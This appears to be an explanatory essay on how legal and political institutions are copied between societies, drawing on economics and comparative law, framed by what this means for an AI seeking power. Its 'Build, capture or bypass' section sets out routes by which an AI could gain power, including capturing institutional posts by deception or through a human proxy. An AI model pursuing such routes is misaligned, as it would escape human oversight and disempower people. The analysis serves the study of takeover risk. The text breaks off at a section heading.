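# Can legal and political institutions be transplanted, and what would the answer mean for an AI seeking power?

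## What are institutions, and what is being asked about AI?

Courts, police forces, parliaments and elections consist partly of written rules and partly of how people respond to them. The written rules are easy to copy. A government can translate another country's criminal code and put it before parliament. But it cannot copy a working court this way, because the code does not contain people's expectation that officials will enforce the court's judgments. That expectation leads debtors to pay, witnesses to turn up, and people with grievances to hire lawyers instead of settling disputes by force.

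Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long studied what happens when a society imports institutions, either by borrowing foreign law or because a foreign power sets up a government on its territory. Writers on artificial intelligence have also taken up the subject. Some think that human power rests more on inherited knowledge and organised cooperation than on clever individuals. If they are right, a very capable AI that sought power would also need institutions, or some way of managing without them.

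### Rules and the people who follow them

An institution is a set of rules together with the enforcement and shared expectations that lead people to follow them. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. The choice of side is arbitrary, but a driver who switched alone would risk a crash. In *Economic Performance Through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1994) similarly describes institutions as formal rules, informal norms and the way people enforce both. In *What Are Institutions?*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2006) defines them as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions", which includes language, money and table manners. He also warns against equating an institution with behaviour. The British monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep, because its powers remain, though powers can lapse if nobody uses them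 for long enough.

Some rules need hardly any enforcement because people have their own reasons to follow them. Hodgson includes language and which side of the road to drive on among these rules. Speakers who want to be understood, for example, have every reason to use words as others do. Rules about taxes and sound money are different because a person can gain by breaking them unnoticed. They usually need an outside authority to enforce them, and that authority depends on further rules about who appoints, pays and obeys it.

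An organisation, such as a football club, is a body of people with a boundary between members and outsiders, someone in charge, and a chain of command. North called institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players. Hodgson objects that a club also runs on internal rules, so organisations are a special kind of institution, and he reports that North accepted this in letters to him. The two descriptions are compatible, and the difference between a player and the rules of the game matters for the question about AI. Someone who gains control of a football club acquires its ground and its bank account, but not the power to change the offside rule.

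A formal rule is usually understood as one that an authority lays down and undertakes to enforce, such as a speed limit. An informal rule is one that people hold each other to without such an authority, such as queueing at a bus stop. North (1991), in *Institutions*, counted constitutions, laws and property rights as formal rules, and taboos, customs and codes of conduct as informal ones. Hodgson points out that writers use "formal" to mean legal, explicit or deliberately designed, and a rule can be some of these without being all of them. A restaurant's dress code, for example, is explicit and designed, but no court enforces it. Formal rules also depend on informal ones. Two firms that sign a contract rely on many ordinary business practices that are not written into it, and no lawyer could include them all.

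The written law, or law on the books, can therefore differ from law in action, which is what courts, officials and citizens actually do. The American jurist Roscoe Pound made this distinction famous in a 1910 article. Hodgson (2006) gives the example of smoking bans that diners ignored in many restaurants in continental Europe. He goes further than most and says that an ignored law is not a rule, and becomes one only when it has been enforced long enough for compliance to become customary. By that standard, a newly copied criminal code is not yet an institution, even if it has been officially published.

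Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that an authority is entitled to be obeyed. A motorist pulls over when a police officer signals, but would drive past a stranger who did the same. A government with legitimacy needs much less force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that even keeping order and collecting taxes depend on widespread voluntary compliance, since no state could coerce everybody all the time. North thought that legitimacy comes from informal norms, and that revolutions disappoint their supporters because a new regime can change the formal rules overnight, but the norms change only gradually.

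State-building means efforts, in this report mostly by foreign powers, to create or rebuild a government able to rule its territory. For example, a foreign ministry might pay for a police academy and have its advisers write the syllabus, in the hope that ten years later a shopkeeper in a provincial town will report a burglary to one of the graduates. The United States attempted state-building on a very large scale in Afghanistan after 2001.

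### What institutions are for

People in rich societies can easily overlook how much they depend on institutions. North explains this dependence through the history of trade. In a small village people know one another, and a cheat suffers the consequences for years, so trade is easy to arrange. Once trade reaches beyond the village, that protection weakens. Merchants who sent goods overseas often sent a relative to sell them, because a relative was less likely to disappear with the proceeds. They paid for armed escorts, or paid tolls to whoever controlled the route. Over time long-distance trade came to depend on standard weights and measures, notaries, consuls and merchant courts, which made it safer to deal with strangers.

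Modern economies consist largely of dealings between strangers, and they need courts and a state that will enforce a contract whoever the parties are. North cites an estimate he made with John Wallis that arranging, checking and enforcing market transactions, including through banking, insurance and trade, took up about a quarter of American national product in 1870 and 45 percent in 1970. The exact share depends on what one counts, but the increase is hard to dispute. As people specialise, they spend more on the arrangements that let them rely on each other.

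An AI that wanted to rent a warehouse, hire a contractor or keep money in a bank would be drawing on the same machinery.

### Where the AI question comes from

One familiar argument for worrying about AI is that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than humans would come to dominate humans. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives a well-known reply. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) It compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may spend all day fetching a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of Bob's advantages, but it was almost entirely other people's intelligence.

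The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the fullest case for this view. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) attribute human cleverness to information that communities share and improve over generations, rather than to innate brainpower. They count political, legal and scientific institutions as part of the resulting "collective brain". A common example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, which South American peoples developed a long procedure to make safe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) observes, however, that harmful amounts of the poison can be too small to taste, so an intelligent cook who dropped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong.

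If individual intelligence were nearly worthless without a society's accumulated knowledge, a brilliant AI working alone would be in Alice's position. But a language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of it, starts out with much of that knowledge. AI Impacts concedes this, and guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at extracting that knowledge and at coordinating. If that guess is right, the cultural account of human success offers little reassurance about AI.

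Some researchers think the question about AI seeking power starts from a misconception. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is wrong to talk of large models as intelligent agents, and that they are best understood as a new way for humans to use information other humans have gathered. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by two of the same researchers, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, compares models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a model is more like an institution than like something that might seize one. This is a useful description of what a model contains, but it does not settle whether a system that someone builds around a model and sets to work on a goal could pursue that goal against other people's wishes. The question about power depends only on whether such a system could do so.

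### Do institutions come with the text?

Part of the disagreement is about know-how. People also learn by copying habits and working beside others, and they inherit objects that carry knowledge nobody has written down. AI Impacts gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built it without being able to state what they knew. Hodgson, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, similarly argues that some knowledge of rules always stays tacit. Few of us could set out the grammar of our own language, for example. But language models write grammatically without anyone having given them a full set of rules, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Knowledge that people cannot articulate may still leave traces in what they write. It is much less clear how far this holds for running a ministry or a police station.

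The other part concerns standing, which an AI could not gain by reading more. Hodgson writes that the institutions any one person faces "reside in the dispositions of other individuals". An AI could know how a judge ought to rule in a case and still have no bailiff who would act on its ruling. AI Impacts makes a similar point about power generally, that what people can get out of their society depends enormously on whether they have a job, get paid, hold citizenship or are president. Humans may choose to grant AI systems few of these things.

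Things might be different if the other individuals were AIs too. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility with Henrich in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025). Patel said that no company knows how to reproduce SpaceX's culture and that companies struggle to preserve their own as staff leave, but that a firm made up of AIs would avoid these problems because its owner could copy every member exactly, a thousand times. Henrich found the idea interesting but worried about copying too faithfully, because an arrangement that works now may fail in ten years when conditions have changed. He also doubted that an AI would have thought of some of history's most important institutional changes, such as the medieval Church's remaking of the European family, which in his account nobody planned. Neither man had evidence from an actual society of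 AIs, and Henrich said he held no strong opinions on the subject.

### Build, capture or bypass

If a very capable AI does seek power, it could relate to institutions in one of three ways, and these imply very different speeds at which it could gain power.

An AI seeking power might have to build institutions from scratch, which would mean establishing rules and getting others to expect that everyone else will follow them. If the followers are human, this can happen only as fast as humans change their expectations, however fast the AI thinks. North called the development of norms that support new rules "a lengthy process", and said nobody knew how to quickly create the flexible institutions behind long-run growth. An AI might master a subject in days and still need years or decades, much of that time in public view, to turn its knowledge into power. If the followers are copies of the AI,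 as in Patel's example, the wait could be far shorter, but the AI would then hold authority only over its copies.

Capture means gaining control of an existing institution while it keeps working and being obeyed. A new managing director can sign contracts on her first morning because the staff, the bank and the suppliers already defer to whoever holds the post. An AI that obtained such a position, openly or by acting through a person who held it, would immediately have the obedience that the institution had built up over years. Power could therefore change hands very fast or not at all, depending on which posts, accounts and legal rights people allow an AI to have, and on whether it can get them by deception if people refuse. It is also uncertain whether staff would keep obeying once they learned that an AI was giving the orders.

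Bypassing an institution means getting what it provides in some other way, or no longer needing it. A household with enough solar panels and batteries can ignore what the electricity company charges. A state could do the equivalent if it had machines to do the work, fight the wars and produce the revenue for which rulers have always depended on their people. How soon an AI could gain power this way depends on how soon there are enough of these machines, and estimates of that differ widely. In many accounts of AI takeover, a system abruptly seizes a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow version that no AI needs to plot, in which firms and governments replace people one function at a time because the machines are cheaper or better.

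An AI could combine these three approaches. The factories that would let it do without human workers currently need suppliers, permits and credit, so bypass might have to begin with capturing a few companies. The approaches also differ in how much warning people would get. People would probably notice an AI founding its own courts, but the slow replacement of human labour might look like ordinary prosperity for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the usual economic statistics could be excellent throughout.

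## Why might institutions be harder to copy than machines?

Importing a foreign machine is usually easier than importing the organisation that runs it. The economist Richard Nelson argues in *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution* that people improve and copy physical technologies, such as seeds and engines, more reliably than social technologies, his term for ways of organising people to get something done. If he is right, the difficulty of copying courts and ministries is part of a wider pattern that also affects factories and schools.

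Nelson developed the idea with Bhaven Sampat. *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive* explains it using a cake recipe. The recipe lists the ingredients and steps, which are the physical technology. When several people bake together, they also need a way to divide and coordinate the work, which the recipe leaves out. This is the social technology, and nearly every economic activity involves both kinds. Nelson regards institutions as the social technologies that have become standard and expected in a society, together with the laws and customs that hold them in place.

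### How people improve machines

Nelson treats progress in both fields as a kind of evolution. People try many ways of doing something, keep the ones that seem to work and copy them from each other. Even engineers who can draw on a strong science cannot predict which design will prove best, so progress depends heavily on trial and comparison.

To copy a practice, people have to be able to say what it is, and it has to stay the same from one use to the next. Otherwise the next adopter gets something different from what succeeded elsewhere. Equipment and materials keep a physical process steady, so a mould turns out the same bottle whoever works the machine. But a way of organising people depends on what they want and what they think they are supposed to be doing, and no manager controls either very closely.

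People also need to find out whether the practice works. That requires a clear, stable standard of success and an effect large enough to notice. A company's profits depend on so many things that the effect of a reorganisation is very hard to pick out.

Engineers can also experiment away from real use. They build a prototype, improve one part of it in a laboratory, and put that part back into the larger machine with some confidence that it will still work. Nelson thinks this seldom succeeds with organisations, because a part that does well in a trial may do badly inside the full system. People therefore learn about social technologies almost entirely from real use.

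These advantages reinforce each other. Scientists can study a standard product with an agreed measure of success, and engineers can use their findings to decide which features matter and what to test. Nelson thinks this is much of the reason the sciences behind machinery are stronger than those behind institutions.

### Corn, vaccines and company structure

One of the four cases Nelson uses to support the argument is hybrid corn, which went on sale in the United States in the 1920s. By the 1950s virtually every corn farmer there was using it. The seed was a definite thing, and farmers agreed that a better seed meant a more profitable one. A farmer who admired his neighbour's crop could buy the same brand and follow the same routine. Soil and climate varied, so a hybrid that thrived in one region might fail in the next, but breeders had a routine method for developing and testing new hybrids,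 and they repeated it in each region. Local differences do little to prevent copying when people have a dependable way of adapting to them.

The standard of success was even clearer for polio vaccines. In 1949 researchers identified the three viruses that cause polio, and Jonas Salk soon developed a vaccine from killed virus. In a large double-blind trial, vaccinated people caught polio substantially less often than the comparison group. In the late 1950s Albert Sabin produced an oral vaccine from weakened live virus, and it probably protected people for longer. Tests at the time found it no more dangerous than Salk's, and most countries soon switched. Because doctors agreed on what a vaccine was for, a new vaccine could replace an established one on the basis of evidence.

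The history of quality circles was very different. In these regular meetings, small groups of workers look for ways to improve what they make. American companies adopted them in the early 1980s to try to match their Japanese competitors. Each firm ran them in its own way, probably with good reason. Some advocates wanted fewer defects and others wanted workers to have more say in management, so they didn't agree on what to measure. Almost all the statistical studies found no significant effect, and fewer articles on the subject appeared after the middle of the decade. Some scholars think the circles contributed to later improvements in quality. Nelson allows that they may be right, but nobody knew how to measure this.

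Nelson's last case is the multidivisional company, or M-form. Large firms used to have one department each for finance, marketing and production, all reporting to top management. Early in the twentieth century, as firms added products and markets, these departments had too many different things to deal with. Some companies split into divisions, each with its own departments and full responsibility for a few products, and left top management to monitor them. The M-form became the standard structure for large, diversified businesses. Yet nobody could run a controlled experiment on it, and it varied between companies and even within one company over time. Nelson knew of no serious research showing that it had become significantly more efficient in fifty years. Its popularity rested on a plausible argument and a good deal of faith, so the spread of an organisational form is weak evidence that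 it works.

Nelson chose his four cases himself, so they cannot show how large the difference is, and he claims only that it holds on average. He points out that progress against breast and prostate cancer was also slow, although the treatments are physical, because doctors had to wait years to learn whether a treatment saved lives. The speed and clarity of feedback may therefore matter more than whether a technology is physical or social. Feedback on national laws is particularly slow and unclear. Hundreds of firms can try different structures at the same time, but a country normally has one criminal code at a time and can change it only through politics.

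### What the surroundings contribute

Nelson's argument is mainly about what reformers can learn, while the Icelandic economist Thráinn Eggertsson pays more attention to the people who have to live under the reform. In *Knowledge and Economic Progress* (2008), he treats beliefs as part of an institution, alongside its rules and their enforcement. Foreign advisers can draft rules and pay for enforcement, but people already have their beliefs when the advisers arrive.

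Eggertsson (2010), in *Mapping Social Technologies in the Cultural Commons*, considers a manufacturing process that moves from a rich country to a poor one. Engineers can read the designs, the imported machinery embodies much of the knowledge, and the owner can hire foreign technicians until local workers have learned the job. The organisation that went with the process is harder to move. Eggertsson sets out the difference in a formula:

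Y = f<sub>ψ</sub>(A<sub>p</sub>, A<sub>s</sub>; X<sub>p</sub>, X<sub>s</sub>)

Y is the firm's output, and A<sub>p</sub> and A<sub>s</sub> are its physical and social technologies. X<sub>p</sub> is the land, labour and capital used to make things, and X<sub>s</sub> is what goes into buying, selling, monitoring and enforcing agreements. The subscript ψ stands for the firm's social surroundings, such as the legal system, corruption and local habits of cooperation. These surroundings affect how much the firm gets out of everything else, and the firm cannot buy them. They directly affect its dealings with people, but only indirectly affect its chemistry or metalwork, which obey the same laws of nature everywhere.

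The same reasoning applies when a government imports a traffic system or company law, except that Y is then safe roads or law-abiding companies. Eggertsson expects such transfers to work best between countries whose surroundings are already similar, such as the Nordic countries. Surroundings also affect which technologies people choose. He notes that farmers may graze animals on land suited to orchards if the state protects landowners poorly. An adviser who gave these farmers seedlings and a manual on fruit growing would not have addressed their reason for not planting trees.

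Unlike seeds, people also change their behavior in response to reform. In the 1960s and 1970s many governments believed in the Phillips curve, a supposedly stable relationship that would let them lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. When they tried to exploit it, the relationship disappeared. One explanation is that businesses and workers anticipated the policy and protected themselves against it. People who stand to lose from a new law also protect themselves, by evading it, campaigning against it or making private arrangements that defeat its purpose. For this reason Eggertsson counts persuasion as a tool of reform alongside rules and enforcement.

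### Are machines really so easy to copy?

Machines also need unwritten skill, which is an obvious objection to contrasting them with institutions. After the Second World War, economists expected poor countries to master modern technology once they had made the necessary investments. Nelson recounts that this proved much too optimistic. Communist countries invested heavily in equipment and education, yet by the late 1970s productivity in most of their industries was clearly low.

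Some of this evidence, however, supports Nelson. Studies have repeatedly found large differences in productivity between plants that belong to the same corporation, make the same things and use the same machinery. Nelson attributes these differences largely to managers' inability to standardise how people work together. If he is right, machines were hard to move partly because organisations were hard to move. Unwritten skill is also easier to pass on when learners see results quickly. A trainee machine operator finds out by the end of the shift whether the machine is working, while a trainee judge may wait years to find out whether her rulings have made lenders more willing to lend.

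The social technologies that did spread fast are harder to dismiss. They include the M-form and the industrial research laboratory, which began in the German dye industry. The economist Vernon Ruttan added agricultural experiment stations, which took hold in the United States, Japan and a number of developing countries. Nelson accepts that the evidence for their value is very strong. He replies that a social technology can be adopted quickly when the problem is well defined, a solution is easy to recognise, the supports it needs are fairly obvious, and the people with the power to make the change want it. Even then, he says, adopters kept struggling to fit the new form to their own circumstances, and they did not build up reliable knowledge the way machine designers did.

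This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that institutions in general are hard to copy. An experiment station has a narrow task and measurable harvests, and it threatens few powerful people. A criminal court has several conflicting purposes and is supposed to rule against people who oppose its existence.

### Why would anyone obey a piece of paper?

Even a reformer who knew exactly how a court should run would have to get people to use and obey it. The former World Bank economist Kaushik Basu addresses this problem in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). In an extract, *Why are some laws ineffective and how do we make them work*, he asks why "ink on paper" should make drivers slow down, or make a traffic warden chase those who don't.

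Economists have usually explained why a driver obeys the speed limit by saying that he weighs the fine, and the chance of having to pay it, against the time saved by speeding. This assumes that the warden will enforce the limit, but he might prefer to take a bribe or rest. He does his job if he expects his superiors to punish him for neglecting it, and they too act on expectations about other people. Basu therefore treats judges, politicians and bureaucrats as self-interested players alongside the citizens. In his account, which Kelley (2018) summarises in *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'*, a law changes what people expect each other to do, but not the game they are playing.

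A law of this kind can succeed only if it points to an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently while others carry on as before. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium, and so is paying bribes in an office where every clerk demands one. Basu gave figures in a 2018 lecture that suggest how far practice can depart from the law. India's Public Distribution System exists to supply cheap grain to poor households, but about 54 percent of the grain was lost or diverted in 2004–05, and still 44 percent three years later.

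Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested the idea in an experiment that varied what participants believed about the legal environment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough on its own. Experimental conditions are very different from those at a real customs post, but the result matches what Basu's theory predicts.

The political scientist Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to rulers in a 1997 article, *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He argues that a constitution lasts only if officials benefit from respecting its limits, which depends on whether citizens act together against an official who oversteps them. Suppose a president can survive protests by the north or by the south, but not by both. If each region expects the other to stay at home, the president can mistreat either one, whatever the constitution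 provides. The economic historian Avner Greif studied medieval merchants who faced this kind of problem. Some formed coalitions that induced rulers to protect their members' lives and property when no higher court could compel the rulers to do so.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes a model with two buyers, one seller and no police. The seller can cheat either buyer, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to trade for a while. A boycott by one buyer doesn't hurt the seller enough to prevent cheating, but a boycott by both does. The buyers privately disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need a public body, such as a court or a respected elder, to sort the seller's actions into permitted and forbidden.

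Such a body can keep order only under two further conditions. Each buyer has to find the body's rulings useful often enough to justify joining costly boycotts on the other's behalf. Each must also be confident that the other will join in, and that everybody knows this. Hadfield and Weingast derive many familiar features of good law from these conditions. For example, rules have to be public, clear and stable because a buyer needs to know how the court will classify an act to predict what the other buyer will do.

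The model is extremely simple, and the paper says that it is not yet known how to create legal order where none exists. But the model does explain why a new code and courtrooms can fail to produce any. The paper also points out that ancient Athens and medieval Iceland had a good deal of legal order without a specialised police force, so state enforcement cannot be the whole explanation.

### One law, two outcomes

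A made-up example shows how much can depend on expectations. Suppose 1,000 people live under a rule, and each gains 20 by breaking it. The courts can punish only 100 people, chosen at random from those who break the rule, and each person punished loses 100. A rule-breaker's expected penalty is therefore 100 times the chance of being punished. A foreign force might raise the courts' limit to 300 people.

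| People breaking the rule | Expected penalty if courts can punish 100 | Expected penalty if courts can punish 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 25 | 75 |
| 500 | 20 | 60 |
| 800 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

With the smaller capacity, people lose by breaking the rule as long as fewer than 500 do it, because the expected penalty is above 20. If everyone breaks it, the expected penalty is only 10 and each person gains by breaking it. General obedience and general disobedience are therefore both stable, so a country that copied the statute and the courts exactly could end up with either.

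Suppose the foreign force arrives. Even if all 1,000 people break the rule, each faces an expected penalty of 30, so each can expect to lose by breaking it, whatever the others do. Obedience becomes the only stable outcome, and a visitor might conclude that the institution had become established.

When the foreigners leave, capacity falls back to 100 and both outcomes are possible again. People who expect their neighbours to go on obeying will obey too. But if they expect more than half of the others to break the rule, they do best to break it themselves, even though their preferences haven't changed. During the occupation, they may have learned to rely on each other, or only that the foreigners were watching. They behave the same way during the occupation in either case, which is one reason outsiders may have trouble foreseeing a collapse like that of the Afghan government in August 2021.

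In reality, courts choose whom to punish, people differ in what they stand to gain, and judges and police may stop working if they expect the state to fall. That last possibility would make the lawless outcome easier to reach than the table suggests.

### Four obstacles

An imported institution can fail because people do not know how to run it, because other institutions it depends on are missing, because powerful people do not want it to work, or because nobody expects anybody else to comply. These causes may look alike to a visitor who finds a courthouse empty, but they call for different remedies. Training more judges, for example, will achieve little if ministers profit from weak courts.

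Missing knowledge affects rulers as well as their subjects. After the First World War, governments restored the gold standard, which tied their currencies to gold, with disastrous results. Eggertsson finds it virtually impossible to believe that the people responsible knew it would fail and expected to benefit. Better knowledge can sometimes replace extra force. In the example above, suppose the courts publish a list of all 1,000 people and promise to punish rule-breakers in that order. The first hundred are certain to be punished if they break the rules, so they obey. The next hundred can see that this puts them at the front of the queue, so they obey too, and so on down the list. Courts that can punish only 100 people can then secure obedience from all 1,000, provided everyone trusts the courts to follow the list and expects the others to reason the same way.

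An institution may fail in a new country, even if everyone there understands it, because the institutions it depends on are missing. The research laboratories of the German dye industry depended on universities that trained chemists, on stricter patent law, and on new rules about who owned an employee's inventions. A country that copied only the laboratory would have had no trained chemists to staff it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and water, found seven types of rule in such arrangements, covering matters such as who may take part and who must be told what. Planners have to choose several rules of each type that also work well together, and the best combination varies from place to place. Some legal scholars, including Pierre Legrand, go further and argue that copying a rule's wording does not reproduce its meaning.

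People may also oppose a reform they understand perfectly well because it threatens their interests. Many political economists think poor countries stay poor mainly because ruling groups block changes that would threaten their position. Eggertsson offers missing knowledge as an additional explanation. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* sets out three conditions under which a constitution enforces itself: it must put clear public limits on the ruler, benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and serve all the politically important groups. An outsider with an army can impose a constitution that fails the last two conditions, but the groups that lose from it have an incentive to wait until the army leaves and then overturn it.

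An institution that everyone wants can still fail if people expect others to break its rules. Suppose that each breach of the rule in the example also does 30 worth of damage, spread over the whole population. If all 1,000 people break the rule, each gains 20, loses 10 in expected penalties and suffers 30 of damage, ending up 20 worse off than if everyone obeyed. Everyone would be glad to switch together, but anyone who switched alone would give up a net gain of 10 and still suffer nearly all the damage. They need a reason to believe that the others will switch at the same moment. Sweden made this kind of change in 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single Sunday morning. Swedish drivers believed the announcement and believed that other drivers did too. A new government can't count on such belief in a country where official announcements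 have rarely meant much.

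## Can law be moved from one country to another?

Despite these obstacles, countries constantly borrow each other's laws. A legal transplant is a rule, code or whole legal system that one society adopts from another or has imposed on it, and much of the world's law began this way. Napoleon's armies took the French civil code of 1804 to the Netherlands, parts of Germany and Poland, where the authorities enacted it in French. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, points out that these countries generally did not return to their old law when Napoleon fell. The Dutch code of 1838 was essentially a translation of the French one, and the Italian code of 1865 largely was too. Bolivia, which no French army ever reached, also copied the code closely. The legal theorist William Twining notes that legal systems have interacted throughout history and have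 rarely been isolated.

Lawyers disagree about what this history proves. If Bolivian judges can work from a French code, law may depend on the surrounding society much less than Eggertsson or Basu would suggest. But the copying itself is not evidence that Bolivians use the code as the French do.

### Why do lawyers copy?

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that a nation's laws should fit its own people so closely that it would be a great coincidence if they suited another. He thought they also had to fit the country's climate, soil, religion, trade, manners and form of government. Graziadei reads this as advice, though readers often take it as an observation that transplants fail. Montesquieu's approach undermined the claim that Roman law, which still applied in much of France, was valid everywhere.

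In the early nineteenth century the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny developed a romantic version of the idea, arguing that law grows out of the character of a people. This was awkward because he also presented Roman law as an inseparable part of the German tradition. His view became standard in European legal thought just as European codes were spreading across the world.

In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the legal historian Alan Watson argued that borrowing is usually the main source of legal change, and that a rule can survive without a close connection to any particular people, time or place. He had studied Roman law, which European universities revived in the eleventh century and lawyers then adapted to societies very unlike ancient Rome. One of his examples is a set of rules about married couples' property. The Visigoths brought it to the Iberian peninsula, and it later passed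 from Spain to California and then to other western states.

Watson explains legal borrowing by the habits of lawyers. Judges and drafters have to justify their decisions by citing an authority. They can cite a respected foreign code, but not a rule that somebody has just invented. A small legal elite can therefore change a country's law without much pressure from anyone else.

The history of land registration fits this account well, because versions of one system spread among places with no obvious shared spirit. In the nineteenth century South Australia adopted a system that a German immigrant, Ulrich Hübbe, had modelled on the one in the Hanseatic trading cities. French colonial officials later introduced versions of it in Tunisia, Madagascar and Morocco, although most of France registered land differently.

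Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, accepts much of this but thinks Watson neglects why lawyers look abroad. Usually some pressure from outside the law makes them want a new rule, and they borrow to get one. Teubner cites William Ewald's research on the American Revolution, which roughly supports Watson on private law, such as contracts and property, but contradicts him on public law, which changed for political reasons. This limit matters because public law includes the constitutions and powers of government that state-builders try to install.

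### Which laws are hardest to move?

Even supporters of legal borrowing accept that some laws move more easily than others. *Legal Transplants and Legal Development* (Mousourakis, 2013) quotes the nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Jhering, who thought only a fool would refuse good medicine because it had not grown in his own garden. But Mousourakis adds that legislators have to find out whether a rule worked in its country of origin, and then whether it would work with their own courts and procedures.

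The labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund tried to say which rules would pass that test. *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) compares two kinds of transfer. A mechanic who moves a carburettor from one car to another only has to fit it properly, while a surgeon who transplants a kidney has to worry that the body will reject it. Laws range between these extremes, with rules on a shipowner's liability close to the carburettor and rules about who holds power close to the kidney.

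Kahn-Freund thought most of the obstacles Montesquieu described had weakened, at least among industrial countries, where people now did similar jobs, lived in similar flats and watched similar television, but that politics had become a much greater obstacle. He advised lawmakers to ask how far a foreign rule owed its existence to a distribution of power that their own country did not share. He meant both the formal powers of courts and ministers and the influence of unions, employers, churches and the legal profession.

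England took even details of its 1969 divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand, although divorce law should be hard to transplant because it is so close to religion and custom. Neighbouring Ireland had a constitutional ban on divorce until voters removed it in 1995. Kahn-Freund attributed the ban to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

Courts and legal procedure have been harder to transplant. In the nineteenth century French and German liberals imported the English jury. Lawyers hated it because it did not fit how judges and advocates shared power in their courts. Germany replaced it in 1924 with a panel of judges and lay jurors who decided cases together, France made the same change in 1932 and 1941, and few people seem to have objected. But many European countries successfully copied France's administrative courts, which hear complaints against the state. After the Second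 World War the British occupiers of north-western Germany introduced English-style local government, and most of the area still used it nearly thirty years later.

Kahn-Freund mainly criticised Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed heavily from the United States. One provision treated collective agreements between employers and unions as contracts. In America such an agreement was usually a formal document for a single plant, written in language a court could interpret. British agreements were often loosely worded stages in a continuing negotiation, and much depended on unwritten custom. The Act also gave a court a part in deciding which union an employer should recognise. In America a regulatory board made such decisions, but Kahn-Freund thought that in Britain they were a matter for ministers, who could answer for them in Parliament.

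He expected these provisions to become textbook examples of rejection. He was more hopeful about the Act's protection against unfair dismissal, a weaker version of German law, because it concerned individual workers rather than the balance of power between organisations. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974, after a change of government, but kept the protection against unfair dismissal. This is good support for his theory, but it is only one case, and the unions' hostility to the Act was already obvious when he was writing.

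Graziadei distrusts general claims about which laws "fit" a society, because the evidence for them is usually anecdotal. A transplant may fail, he argues, for a more specific reason, such as opposition from people who would lose by it. This objection weakens Montesquieu's argument more than Kahn-Freund's, because Kahn-Freund was largely writing about such people. Teubner's more serious criticism is that Kahn-Freund, writing during the Cold War, overrated politics and underrated everything else that law depends on, especially how each country organises its economy.

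### Does a rule keep its meaning?

Pierre Legrand, in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”* (the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article), argues that nobody can move a legal rule from one country to another. He reasons that a string of words is a rule only if it means something, so the meaning is part of the rule. The words do not fully settle that meaning, because somebody has to apply them, and how a judge does so depends on her language, upbringing and legal training. Legrand thinks that English children are common lawyers in the making long before they consider studying law. To transplant a rule, a country would have to import the meaning along with the words. At best, it imports "a meaningless form of words", in a line that Graziadei quotes, and local lawyers give those words a new meaning in the light of their own culture.

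Judges in different countries may interpret even a seemingly clear law differently. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, give the example of a law against stealing. A judge may have to decide whether it covers someone who overgrazes a common pasture, and judges from a country of private farms could easily disagree with judges from a country where villages share their land.

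Watson replied that Legrand had misrepresented him and that he had never believed a borrowed rule would work exactly as it did in its country of origin. He observed that even within one country, a ban on cocaine means different things to a petty dealer, a recreational user and a police officer. By "transplant" he meant that one society had copied another's rules, concepts or legal structures. Legrand would not call this a transplant unless the surrounding culture moved too. Watson concluded that the two of them were largely talking at cross-purposes.

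He was right about the question of whether transplants are possible. Watson and Legrand both accepted that lawyers copy words from abroad and that the words then work differently. But they disagreed about how much the copying achieves. Watson thought identical rules make two legal systems much more similar, so a European civil code would bring greater uniformity. Legrand thought differences of culture and legal thinking would persist despite the shared wording. Settling this disagreement would require evidence about what courts do.

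Watson's definition is also of limited use to a government that wants working courts. By his standard, a country that copies a code has transplanted it, even if most of its citizens ignore it. His many examples of successful borrowing are therefore largely examples of law on the books, and they are not evidence that law in action moves as easily.

Legrand's claim that only empty words can move is too strong. Graziadei replies that people also misunderstand each other within a single language, and that several countries manage with laws in more than one language. Mousourakis objects that the claim exaggerates cultural differences and contradicts history. It is easier to defend the milder claim that judges in a new country may apply the same words differently. For example, Italy and the Netherlands took over an article of the French civil code on damage done by things in a person's care. French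 judges gradually turned the article into a general system of liability without fault, while Italian and Dutch judges did not and stayed closer to the text. A country that wanted French law as the French practised it would also have had to follow French judges' decisions, and keep following them as they changed.

### What happens around an imported rule?

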